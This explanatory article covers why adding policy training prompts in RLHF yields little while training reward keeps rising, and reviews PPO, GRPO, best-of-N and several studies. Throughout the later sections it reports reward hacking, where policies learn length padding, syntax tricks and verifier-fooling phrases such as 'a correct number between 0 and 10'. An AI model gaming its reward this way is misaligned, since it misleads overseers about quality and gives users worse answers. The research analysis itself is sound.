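# Why more policy training data adds little in RLHF while the training reward keeps rising

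## How policy training works and what its curves measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of which response to a prompt is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training today, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

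Training the policy on more prompts does not reliably produce a better model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that the reward kept rising during training while scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports no improvement from a larger prompt set. The reward model is the most obvious explanation, since a language model can learn to score well on it without getting better at anything else. Several other causes could make benchmark scores level off in the same way, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

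### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This turned a model that continued internet text into one that answered requests.

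Next came the preference data. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a label for the better one. The reward model is a language model with a changed final layer, so that it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its loss on a pair, where the contractor preferred response a to response b, is

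loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point for response a means a predicted 73% chance that a person would choose it, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training widens the lead of responses that people chose and shrinks or reverses the lead of responses they rejected.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and a response to one prompt can score higher than a response to another without being better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained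 on the labels of four groups of contractors predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time.

Hou and colleagues trained their reward model on preference pairs for open-ended chat, and for maths and programming on labels marking each response as correct or incorrect. Its score on maths and programming tasks is therefore more like an estimate of the probability that the response is correct.

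### Policy training

In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the thing that acts. The policy training data consists only of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them, with no human labels. The policy writes responses and the reward model scores them, so at this stage the policy learns about quality only through the reward model. Adding more prompts gives the reward model more responses to score but adds no new human judgments.

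The training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures that movement as the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses, and it starts at zero. If the policy is ten times as likely as π₀ to write a response, the log ratio for that response is 2.3, which lowers the reward by 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from responses by earlier models, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from those.

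PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the two algorithms that dominate the literature, works in rounds. In each round, the policy responds to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the responses. PPO then computes an advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. The expected result comes from a value model, another network that predicts the eventual reward from a half-written response. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It also limits how much one round can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. With a band of 20%, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50 stops contributing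 once its probability passes 0.60.

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected score. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives that advantage. In RLHF, PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term. Hou and colleagues normalised rewards within each prompt's group for both algorithms.

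An invented example shows one update. The prompt is "How do I keep bread from going stale?" and the policy writes four responses:

| Response | Reward score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Long, well formatted, but recommends the fridge, where bread stales faster | 1.9 | +1.4 |
| Short and correct | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Correct but rambling | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Off the subject | 0.5 | −1.4 |

The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The update makes every token of the long response more likely, including the bad advice about the fridge, and makes the off-topic response less likely. It barely changes the probability of the two responses in between. The policy therefore learns to stay on the subject, but it also learns the bad advice. Many other prompts contribute to the same update, so a single mistake by the reward model has little effect, but the effects of a mistake that recurs across prompts,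 such as overrating length, accumulate.

If the same prompt yields scores of 3.07, 3.01, 2.99 and 2.93 late in training, the mean is 3.00 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are exactly the same as before: 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Normalisation has enlarged differences of a few hundredths of a point, which may well be mostly error when the reward model is learned. If all four scores were equal, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since updated), describes recent recipes that address both problems. The recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, discards groups with identical rewards and no longer divides by the standard deviation, to avoid inflating the signal from questions that are too easy or too hard. It also drops the KL penalty,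 but it is designed for training on checkable answers, where there is no learned reward model whose scores could become unreliable as the policy changes.

### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can also improve responses without policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged model generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Hou and colleagues evaluated their reward models this way. This comparison is useful because it measures how well the reward model selects among responses, independently of the training algorithm.

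Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of responses, by an amount that simple calculus gives. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is the integral of N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹), which works out to

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

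This assumes that no two responses tie, and ties can only make the true figure lower. Picking the best of 4 gives a KL divergence of 0.64, the best of 16 gives 1.84, and the best of 64 gives 3.17. Each further step away from the starting model therefore takes several times as many samples as the last. Policy training isn't limited in this way and typically moves much further.

### Four meanings of "more data"

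Developers can add distinct prompts, so that the policy trains on questions it has not seen before. The disappointing results concern this kind of increase in data.

Researchers can sample more responses to each prompt. This gives a steadier estimate of the group average and a better chance of finding a rare good response, but it adds no new prompts. The number of responses per prompt varies widely. Hou and colleagues tried 1 to 16, *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried 8 to 2,048 in *IsoCompute Playbook*. Hou and colleagues enlarged the batch in proportion, so that runs with more responses per prompt still made the same number of updates.

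Policy training can reuse prompts. A second pass in supervised training shows the model identical text, but a policy that has changed since the first pass writes different responses, so it can still learn from an old prompt. This reuse has a limit, as Cheng and colleagues found when they trained on maths problems with checkable answers. Performance kept improving up to 512 responses per problem when they used 6,000 problems, but the same setting with only 500 problems led to overfitting, and scores on unseen problems fell.

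They can also collect more preference data, which changes the reward model and therefore the training target. The other three increases only change how hard and how broadly the policy is trained toward the existing target. Advice about data in RLHF can sound contradictory when it omits this distinction. Hou and colleagues recommend gathering as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

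Distinct prompts and repeated passes are easy to confuse with a third quantity, the number of updates. Let D be the number of distinct prompts, E the number of passes over them, B the number of prompts in each update and M the number of updates. Then

D × E = B × M

In a single pass E equals 1, so with a fixed batch size M is D divided by B. Hou and colleagues made one update for every 128 prompts, so one pass over 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 updates. A graph of performance over such a run has the same shape whether its horizontal axis counts prompts or updates. If the line flattens halfway, the policy may have had nothing new to learn from the second 100,000 prompts, or more updates may not have helped whatever prompts were used. KL divergence also tends to grow during the run, which is another possible explanation. A shrinking learning rate could flatten the line too, but Hou and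 colleagues kept theirs constant.

Separating the effect of new prompts from the effect of more updates takes at least two runs. One could use 200,000 prompts once and the other 50,000 prompts four times, which gives both the same number of updates. If both end at the same level, prompt variety was not the limit. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes such an experiment on mathematical reasoning, with the total amount of data fixed and the mix of difficulty preserved in each subset. The number of updates mattered much more than the number of distinct problems, at least for moderate reuse. This is evidence that single-pass curves do not always measure how much new prompts help, though a result from mathematics may not carry over to open-ended chat.

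### Reading the curves

Training reward is the average score the policy's responses get during training from the reward it is trained on. The graphs show raw scores, because normalised scores average zero within every group and would produce a flat line. In a single pass, each prompt is new to the policy when the reward model scores its response, so a rising training reward cannot come from memorising those prompts. However, with a reward model trained on pairs, the average may shift just because the mix of prompts has changed.

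Downstream performance means results on benchmarks or human evaluations that play no part in the training reward. It often differs from training reward in how the responses are generated, as well as in who judges them. Hou and colleagues tested their policies with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while training uses random samples. If a policy solves a maths problem in 60% of its samples and also under greedy decoding, training that raises the 60% to 95% increases the reward, but the benchmark already counted the problem as solved. The two curves could therefore diverge somewhat even with a perfect reward model.

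Gold reward exists only in simulations, where researchers use a strong reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They label preference pairs with the gold model, train a weaker reward model on those labels, and then train the policy against the weaker model. Every response then has two scores, one from the weaker model, which the policy is trained to increase, and one from the gold model, which serves as the standard. Gold scores only approximate human judgement, but researchers can compute them at every training step, which is impractical with human ratings.

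With these quantities on a graph, four patterns need separate names.

| Pattern | Reward on training prompts | Same reward on unseen prompts | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Rises or levels off | Rises or levels off | Rises, then stays level |
| Reward gap | Rises | Rises | Falls behind the reward but does not drop |
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Rises | Peaks, then drops |
| Overfitting to the prompts | Rises | Levels off or drops | Levels off or drops |

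A plateau means that downstream performance has stopped improving, whatever the cause. If the training reward keeps rising during the plateau, the run also shows a reward gap, provided the benchmark is a fair measure of quality. It may not be, since scores can also flatten when a benchmark is nearly solved or tests something the training prompts didn't cover. The size of a gap is also hard to judge outside simulations, because training reward is then measured in points and downstream performance in percentages of correct answers.

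Over-optimisation requires downstream quality to fall. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert sketches a training reward that keeps climbing while downstream quality peaks and then declines. The horizontal axis may show updates or KL divergence. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a statistic loses its value once people use it as a target. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which the policy does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does earn higher scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people wanted.

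The easiest check is to run the reward model on the policy's responses to prompts held back from training. A gap between those scores and the training reward suggests overfitting. If the two rise together, only a judge other than the reward model can show whether quality is improving, flat or getting worse.

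## Training runs in which benchmark scores level off while reward rises

In late 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF benefit from more computing power. In one experiment, they tracked policies during training on more than 200,000 prompts. Reward kept rising while benchmark scores leveled off, and most of the prompts added very little to those scores.

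### One pass over 200,000 prompts

The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. About 40% of the data was open-ended chat, 30% maths and 30% programming. In each round the policy answered 1,024 prompts, enough for eight updates. One pass through the data took about 1,560 updates, or about 195 rounds.

The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well a model responds to open-ended requests. Hou and colleagues removed the maths and reasoning questions from AlignBench so it would measure only general preference. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when comparing finished models.

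MATH and LiveCodeBench show the pattern most plainly, with a fast early rise and then only marginal gains. Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF as then practised could not benefit from more prompts in the way that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning benefit from more text. The whole improvement from reinforcement learning was also modest, as their comparison of finished models shows:

| Training | Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
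|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO | 9B | 4 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 32B | 4 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
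| GRPO | 9B | 16 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32B | 16 | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

The average benchmark score rises by 1.3 to 3.2 points. MATH improves by 3.2 to 5.3 points and GPQA by 2.3 to 6.1, but MMLU and GSM8K barely change with this training, which lowers the average. With gains this small, a curve that rose by half a point in its second half would look flat on a graph, so it is safer to say that scores level off than that they stop rising.

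### What moved the final scores

Sampling more responses to each prompt helped most between one and four responses, and less after that. With the 9B reward model, going from 4 to 16 responses raised the average score by 0.7 points under PPO and 1.1 under GRPO. With the 32B reward model, the same increase added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Policies trained with more responses per prompt gained reward faster, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. On AlignBench, the score dropped significantly at 16 responses.

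Hou and colleagues trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same data. With four responses per prompt, switching from the 9B to the 32B model raised the policy's scores on reasoning benchmarks by 1.2 points under PPO and 1.6 under GRPO. This is the best evidence in the study that the quality of the reward limits the policy. On AlignBench, however, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted the noise in the human preference labels. The maths and programming labels marked responses as right or wrong, which leaves less room for that kind of noise.

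GRPO and PPO reached benchmark averages within half a point of each other, even though GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and lengthened responses more. Distance from the starting model can't fully explain the plateau, because GRPO should then have scored noticeably worse.

Hou and colleagues also compared policy training with best-of-N sampling, using the average score on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K. Using the reward model to select among N responses improved scores considerably more than PPO training with N responses per prompt. So the reward model could be used to select better answers than the policy learned to give. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that policy training has room to improve, and it looks like evidence against blaming the reward model.

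However, the comparison favours best-of-N in two ways. Best-of-N gets N attempts at each test question, while the policy gets one. Best-of-N also applies the reward model to an unchanged model, whose responses resemble those in the reward model's training data. After a thousand updates, a policy writes responses that have been selected for high scores, and these are harder to score accurately. Hou and colleagues found that selection still mostly worked on responses from a different model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, but that model had not been trained against their reward models. A better test would be to run best-of-N on the policy itself, early and late in training. If the reward model could still pick out better answers at the end, the problem would be the training algorithm.

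With a 32B reward model, RLHF raised the average score on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA by 4.4 points for a 9B policy but only 1.9 points for a 200B policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had already found in simulations that larger policies gain less from the same reward model. This may be partly because larger models start with fewer mistakes to correct. The 9B model started at about 32% on these three benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. For 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200B model would have had to start at about 71%, which would have been remarkable in 2024. Less room for improvement therefore probably explains some of the decline but not all of it. A 32B reward model may also have trouble finding the mistakes of a policy six times its size.

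### Whether reward model error explains the plateau

Hou and colleagues conjecture that inaccurate reward models add substantial noise to policy training, and they mention the training algorithms as another possible cause. Their experiments do not settle the question.

When the reward climbs while benchmark scores level off, the policy has learned to produce something the reward model reliably scores higher. The policy may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, or it may have improved in a way the benchmarks don't measure. The word "noise" doesn't quite fit this result, because random scoring errors would slow the policy's learning but wouldn't make the reward climb, since the policy can't learn to trigger them.

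The policy may well have improved in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, because about 40% of the data was chat and the training reward averages over all prompts. If the policy steadily improved at chat but not at maths, the reward would rise while MATH scores stayed flat, even if the reward model made no errors. Chat scores may even dominate the average, since a loss that compares pairs of responses sets no upper limit on them, while an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct can't exceed 1. Separate reward curves for chat, maths and programming would have largely settled whether this happened.

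The benchmark curves also average runs with different reward models and different numbers of responses per prompt, so the published plateau could come from averaging some runs that over-optimised with others that were still improving. Suppose one run's score goes from 50 to 53 and back to 51, while another's goes from 50 to 52 and then to 54. Their average goes from 50 to 52.5 and stays there.

The experiment also increased the number of updates in step with the number of prompts, and it had no gold reward, which matters more for the question of reward model error. An independent check is fairly easy for maths, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one. The reward came from a verifier, a model that decides whether a final answer matches the known solution. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o judge the policy's responses as well.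 With a small fine-tuned verifier, the two judgements agreed for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's judgements, test accuracy dropped, and training eventually collapsed. The fine-tuned verifier had done well on a fixed set of responses, yet neither a rule-based verifier nor a verifier model without the fine-tuning had this problem. A reward model's accuracy before policy training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy near the end.

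Hou and colleagues' main finding is, by the definitions used here, a plateau with a reward gap, without that final drop. Most of their benchmarks show no over-optimisation, but all four PPO policies finished below the starting model on MMLU, by as much as 2 points, and AlignBench scores fell at 16 responses per prompt. The MMLU loss may be ordinary forgetting, since four GRPO policies trained with the same reward models averaged about 71.5, about the same as the starting model.

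An earlier study of why RLHF saturates, *It Takes Two* (2024), tested the conjecture about reward errors more directly. It found that the reward model and the policy each did well on new data when tested separately, but that the reward model judged many of the policy's responses poorly during reinforcement learning. Removing the data on which the two disagreed improved RLHF. At least in that setting, some prompts made training worse because of the reward model's mistakes.

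### Later runs in which scores fell

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 contain clearer cases of damage. The best known is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which shows the reward from a helpfulness reward model rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because more steps with them risked this kind of failure.

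DeepSeek trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so a simple bias toward length is unlikely to be the cause. But all of the pairs concerned non-reasoning questions, so the reward model was not trained to judge programming. The policy may have exploited flaws in the helpfulness score, as DeepSeek believes, or it may have become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming skill. Human ratings of helpfulness over the same training steps would distinguish these two explanations.

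The R1 project also provides evidence that long training alone does not make benchmark scores level off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained only with rule-based rewards, ran for 10,400 steps while its accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2025 study with the enlarged prompt set, found that test scores in its own runs kept improving on tasks with a reasoning verifier but declined late in training under other rewards.

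A bad reward in one subject can lower scores in another. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that read images and text, describes a training run with a carefully tuned verifier for science and maths and poorly tuned ones for general questions about images. On questions about a single image, the model changed its responses in ways that raised the reward but not accuracy. On questions about several images, it repeatedly found shortcuts that fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science and maths reward stopped growing and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply, although their own verifier was sound. In pilot runs of more than 500 iterations, one model learned to answer counting problems with the phrase "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some of the judging models accepted.

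These verifiers used reference answers, unlike a reward model trained on human preferences. The spillover is still relevant to Hou and colleagues' experiment, which trained one policy on chat, maths and programming together. A flat MATH curve in such a run doesn't prove that the maths reward was at fault, because a flaw in the chat reward could have limited the policy's improvement in all three areas.

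Researchers can also test for over-optimisation by optimising the policy less strongly for reward. If the policy is exploiting the reward model, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model should lower the reward and improve quality. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports this result for PPO, where raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and raised the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. This is better evidence than reward and quality curves that diverge during training, because the researchers changed how strongly the policy was optimised for reward and measured the effect on quality.

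The problem persists with newer reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward comes from a 4B model that generates reasoning before each judgment. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by that model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502.

### Later runs in which reward and benchmarks rose together

Other recent runs show no such split, at least over the length their developers chose. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a later model in the family that Hou and colleagues used. When that model was trained to follow instructions, its benchmark score rose with the reward for roughly 1,000 steps, without clear signs of reward hacking. The reward combined fixed rules, a learned reward model and a model that writes critiques, so a response had to satisfy all three. The benchmark also measured the same skill as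 the reward, which Hou and colleagues' benchmarks only partly did. The result is encouraging for mixed rewards, but it doesn't show that a learned reward model alone could have kept the benchmark score rising for as long.

The GLM-4.5 team built a balanced set of about 5,000 prompts in 139 fine-grained categories for its broad training across subjects. Hou and colleagues collected about 40 times as many.

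*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes instruction training with an even more cautious reward. Each prompt came with a list of conditions, some checked by a program and others judged by a language model, and a response earned a reward only if it met all of them. Over 90 updates, the reward rose without flattening, and the score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, rose from 63.8 to 77.8. When the team added desirable but optional conditions, about ten per prompt, the policy started to write long and redundant answers to satisfy as many as it could. The successful run used 256 prompts per update, or about 23,000 in total. That is roughly an eighth of the way through Hou and colleagues' experiment, when their scores were probably still rising too.

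The most informative contrast is *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), in which NVIDIA models went through a separate RLHF stage before any training on checkable answers. The reward came from a 72B reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The stage used no KL penalty and lasted about 800 updates of 128 prompts each, or about 102,000 prompts in total. That total includes repeats, because the prompts came from the same 82,000 pairs.

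| Benchmark | 8B before RLHF | 8B after | 14B before RLHF | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (responses to difficult user requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

The gains on LiveCodeBench are two or three times the size of those in Hou and colleagues' study, although the NVIDIA team had removed maths and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. The team attributes the improvement to more concise reasoning, which left the policy more room to complete hard problems within the test's token limit. Before RLHF, the models' reasoning was long-winded and repetitive. RLHF capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model normally scored only the final answer. If the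 policy didn't finish reasoning, the reward model scored the unfinished text instead and tended to score it low, so the policy learned to reason more briefly.

If that account is right, it could explain the early gains and later flattening even if the reward model is accurate. Once the policy has stopped rambling, training on more everyday requests would do little to improve its programming. The same could apply to Hou and colleagues' runs, but their responses grew longer during training, so the policy would have to have lost a bad habit other than wordiness.

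IFEval scores fell instead, by 20.8 points for the 8B model and 13.6 for the 14B. The NVIDIA team gives two reasons: the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model gave high scores to qualities that people like even when they conflicted with a strict instruction. For example, a well-written 350-word response can earn a high reward and still break a 300-word limit. A later training stage, in which a program checked whether responses followed the instructions, brought the 8B model back up to 83.3, so the loss was not permanent. One training run thus produced large gains on four benchmarks and a clear loss on another, so a graph of it could show progress or over-optimisation depending on the benchmark chosen.

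The NVIDIA team also varied the reward model, from 7B to 72B, with a fixed 7B policy. The 7B reward model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better response, and the 72B model scored 95.2. Despite the similar scores, the policy trained with the 7B reward model earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The policy trained with the larger reward model finished about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, but the two policies differed by less than a point on programming.

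Steadier training with the 7B reward model bought surprisingly little. The team used a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss and limits on extreme rewards to extend the useful part of the run:

| Best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 updates | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 550 updates | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 950 updates | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

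From 550 to 950 updates, the unadjusted ArenaHard score rose by 2 points, but the score adjusted for features such as length and formatting fell slightly, as did the maths score. The three rows come from different recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training duration. The results are consistent with the idea that a policy can learn only a limited amount from a weak reward model, and that it mostly learns style with further training.

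Improving the reward model without changing the length of training gives a cleaner test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before comparing responses. The developers trained it with a second model that penalised correct preferences reached through faulty reasoning. After 200 steps of policy training, the policy with the improved reward model scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark, so reward quality was evidently limiting the policy. The experiment doesn't show whether a better reward model also postpones the plateau or only raises it, and neither does Hou and colleagues' comparison of 9B and 32B reward models. The difference matters when deciding how many prompts to use, because a higher plateau that arrives at the same point gives no reason to collect more.

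Benchmark scores sometimes level off because they count only results that pass a threshold. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning in software and tool-use environments, which followed an RLHF stage. More training kept improving the model's coverage scores across tasks, but the official benchmark scores, which apply a threshold, did not move. If a task counts as solved only when ten tests pass, for example, a model that goes from passing six to passing nine gets no higher score. The developers stopped training at that point, and they leave open whether a longer run would eventually have brought enough tasks past the threshold to raise the benchmark scores.

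## Experiments that add or select prompts

When benchmark scores level off in a single run, it is hard to tell whether other prompts would have kept them rising. Several teams have tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the reward the same. The largest such experiment is in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, who expanded a set of one million prompts to about six times its size and got no overall improvement.

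### Five million new prompts

The original million prompts came from public sources and human annotators and covered maths, programming, instruction following, creative writing and logic. Shen and colleagues added more, mainly from open-source collections. The number added is five million in their main text but six million in a figure caption, which may mistakenly include the original million.

They trained policies of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters with PPO, using three kinds of reward. For programming, a task verifier ran the code against unit tests. For questions with a known solution, a generative reward model compared the policy's response with that solution. Open-ended prompts have no right answer, so an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs first picked the best of several responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. The generative reward model then compared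 the policy's response with that pick. The generative reward model's scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the two responses are equally good.

The smaller policy scored 37.7 on an in-house test set whether it was trained on the original prompts or the enlarged set. With the enlarged set, scores for programming, logic, science and knowledge rose by less than a point each, while the score for unfamiliar kinds of task fell from 40.5 to 39.0. The overall score in that run peaked at about step 3,500 and then gradually declined, which looks more like over-optimisation than a plateau.

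The description of the experimental setup omits the batch size, so it is unclear how many of the new prompts the policy ever answered. At 256 prompts per step, 4,000 steps would use about a million prompts, no more than the original set contained. Getting through all six million in 4,000 steps would require 1,500 prompts per step. If the batches were small, the experiment mainly compared different mixtures of prompts rather than different numbers of them. The result would still show that the new prompts were no better than the old ones, but it would provide little evidence about what happens when a policy answers six times as many.

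### Why the new prompts did not help

To find the cause, Shen and colleagues examined the reward model's scores for responses to the new prompts. About 90% were above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference. That rate is implausibly high because, for open-ended prompts, the reference was already the best of several responses. The same paper notes that RLHF did only about as well as picking the best of five responses from the fine-tuned model. If the references were of that quality, an accurate judge would favour the policy about half the time.

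The researchers then read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of syntax that raised the score without improving the answer. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores. This is more direct evidence of reward model error than a pair of diverging curves, because people compared the actual responses. The evidence would be stronger with a count, but the paper reports only that the problem affected a "substantial portion" of the high-scoring responses.

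The diagnosis fits open-ended prompts better than maths prompts. One passage lists maths among the skills that improved and then declined in this run, but a later one reports that maths and programming scores rose steadily throughout.

### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

If a high score is a warning sign, prompts with low scores should be safer to train on and leave the policy more to learn. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. They first normalised the scores within each subject, because scores are generally higher in some subjects than in others. Adding the selected prompts to the original million gave a training set about a quarter the size of the enlarged one.

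With only the original million prompts, the 25B policy's test scores levelled off after about 2,000 steps. With the selected prompts added, the scores were similar up to that point but kept improving until step 4,000. Because changing the prompts moved the plateau, the one at step 2,000 was not a fixed limit of the model or of PPO.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results noticeably worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce in real-world collections. But the mix of prompts also changed, with new prompts making up about a third of the training set when they kept 10% and more than two thirds when they kept 50%. If all the runs had the same number of steps, those with larger selections also trained on fewer of the original million prompts.

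Without a random tenth of the new prompts for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding a modest number of new ones. Even if choosing low-scoring prompts made the difference, a prompt may score low because it is difficult, because the policy handles its topic badly, or because the policy has not found a way to exploit the reward on it. Selecting for low scores changes all three together, and normalising by subject evens out only the broadest differences in topic.

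The team also changed the order of training. The policy began with programming prompts alone, then maths prompts joined them, and the full mixture came last. The following scores are for both changes together:

| Policy and test set | Original million | Selected prompts and new order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25B, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| 150B, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
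| 25B, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| 150B, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |

The harder test set is the fairer measure, although it shares some prompts with the first. Shen and colleagues tested each run on the first set every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint, which inflates the scores on that set. On the harder set, prompt selection alone raised the 150B policy's score by 1.1 points, and the new order added 0.3. The largest gain in any subject was 3.9 points, in science and maths.

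Human evaluators also preferred the new version of the 150B policy, scoring it 67.6 overall against 64.4 for the policy trained on the original million (p = 0.01). Science and maths was the only category with a statistically significant gain, from 76.7 to 80.6. Programming rose by 3.8 points (p = 0.12), but evaluators noticed more problems with how code was displayed. The human scores make it unlikely that the improvement is an artefact of the automated tests, but they don't show which of the two changes was responsible.

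### How long scores rose under each reward

The same project compared the three kinds of reward by how long test scores kept rising:

| Reward | Test scores |
|---|---|
| Task verifiers, such as unit tests | Rose throughout training |
| Comparison with a known solution | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Learned preference score, or comparison with a response chosen by one | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

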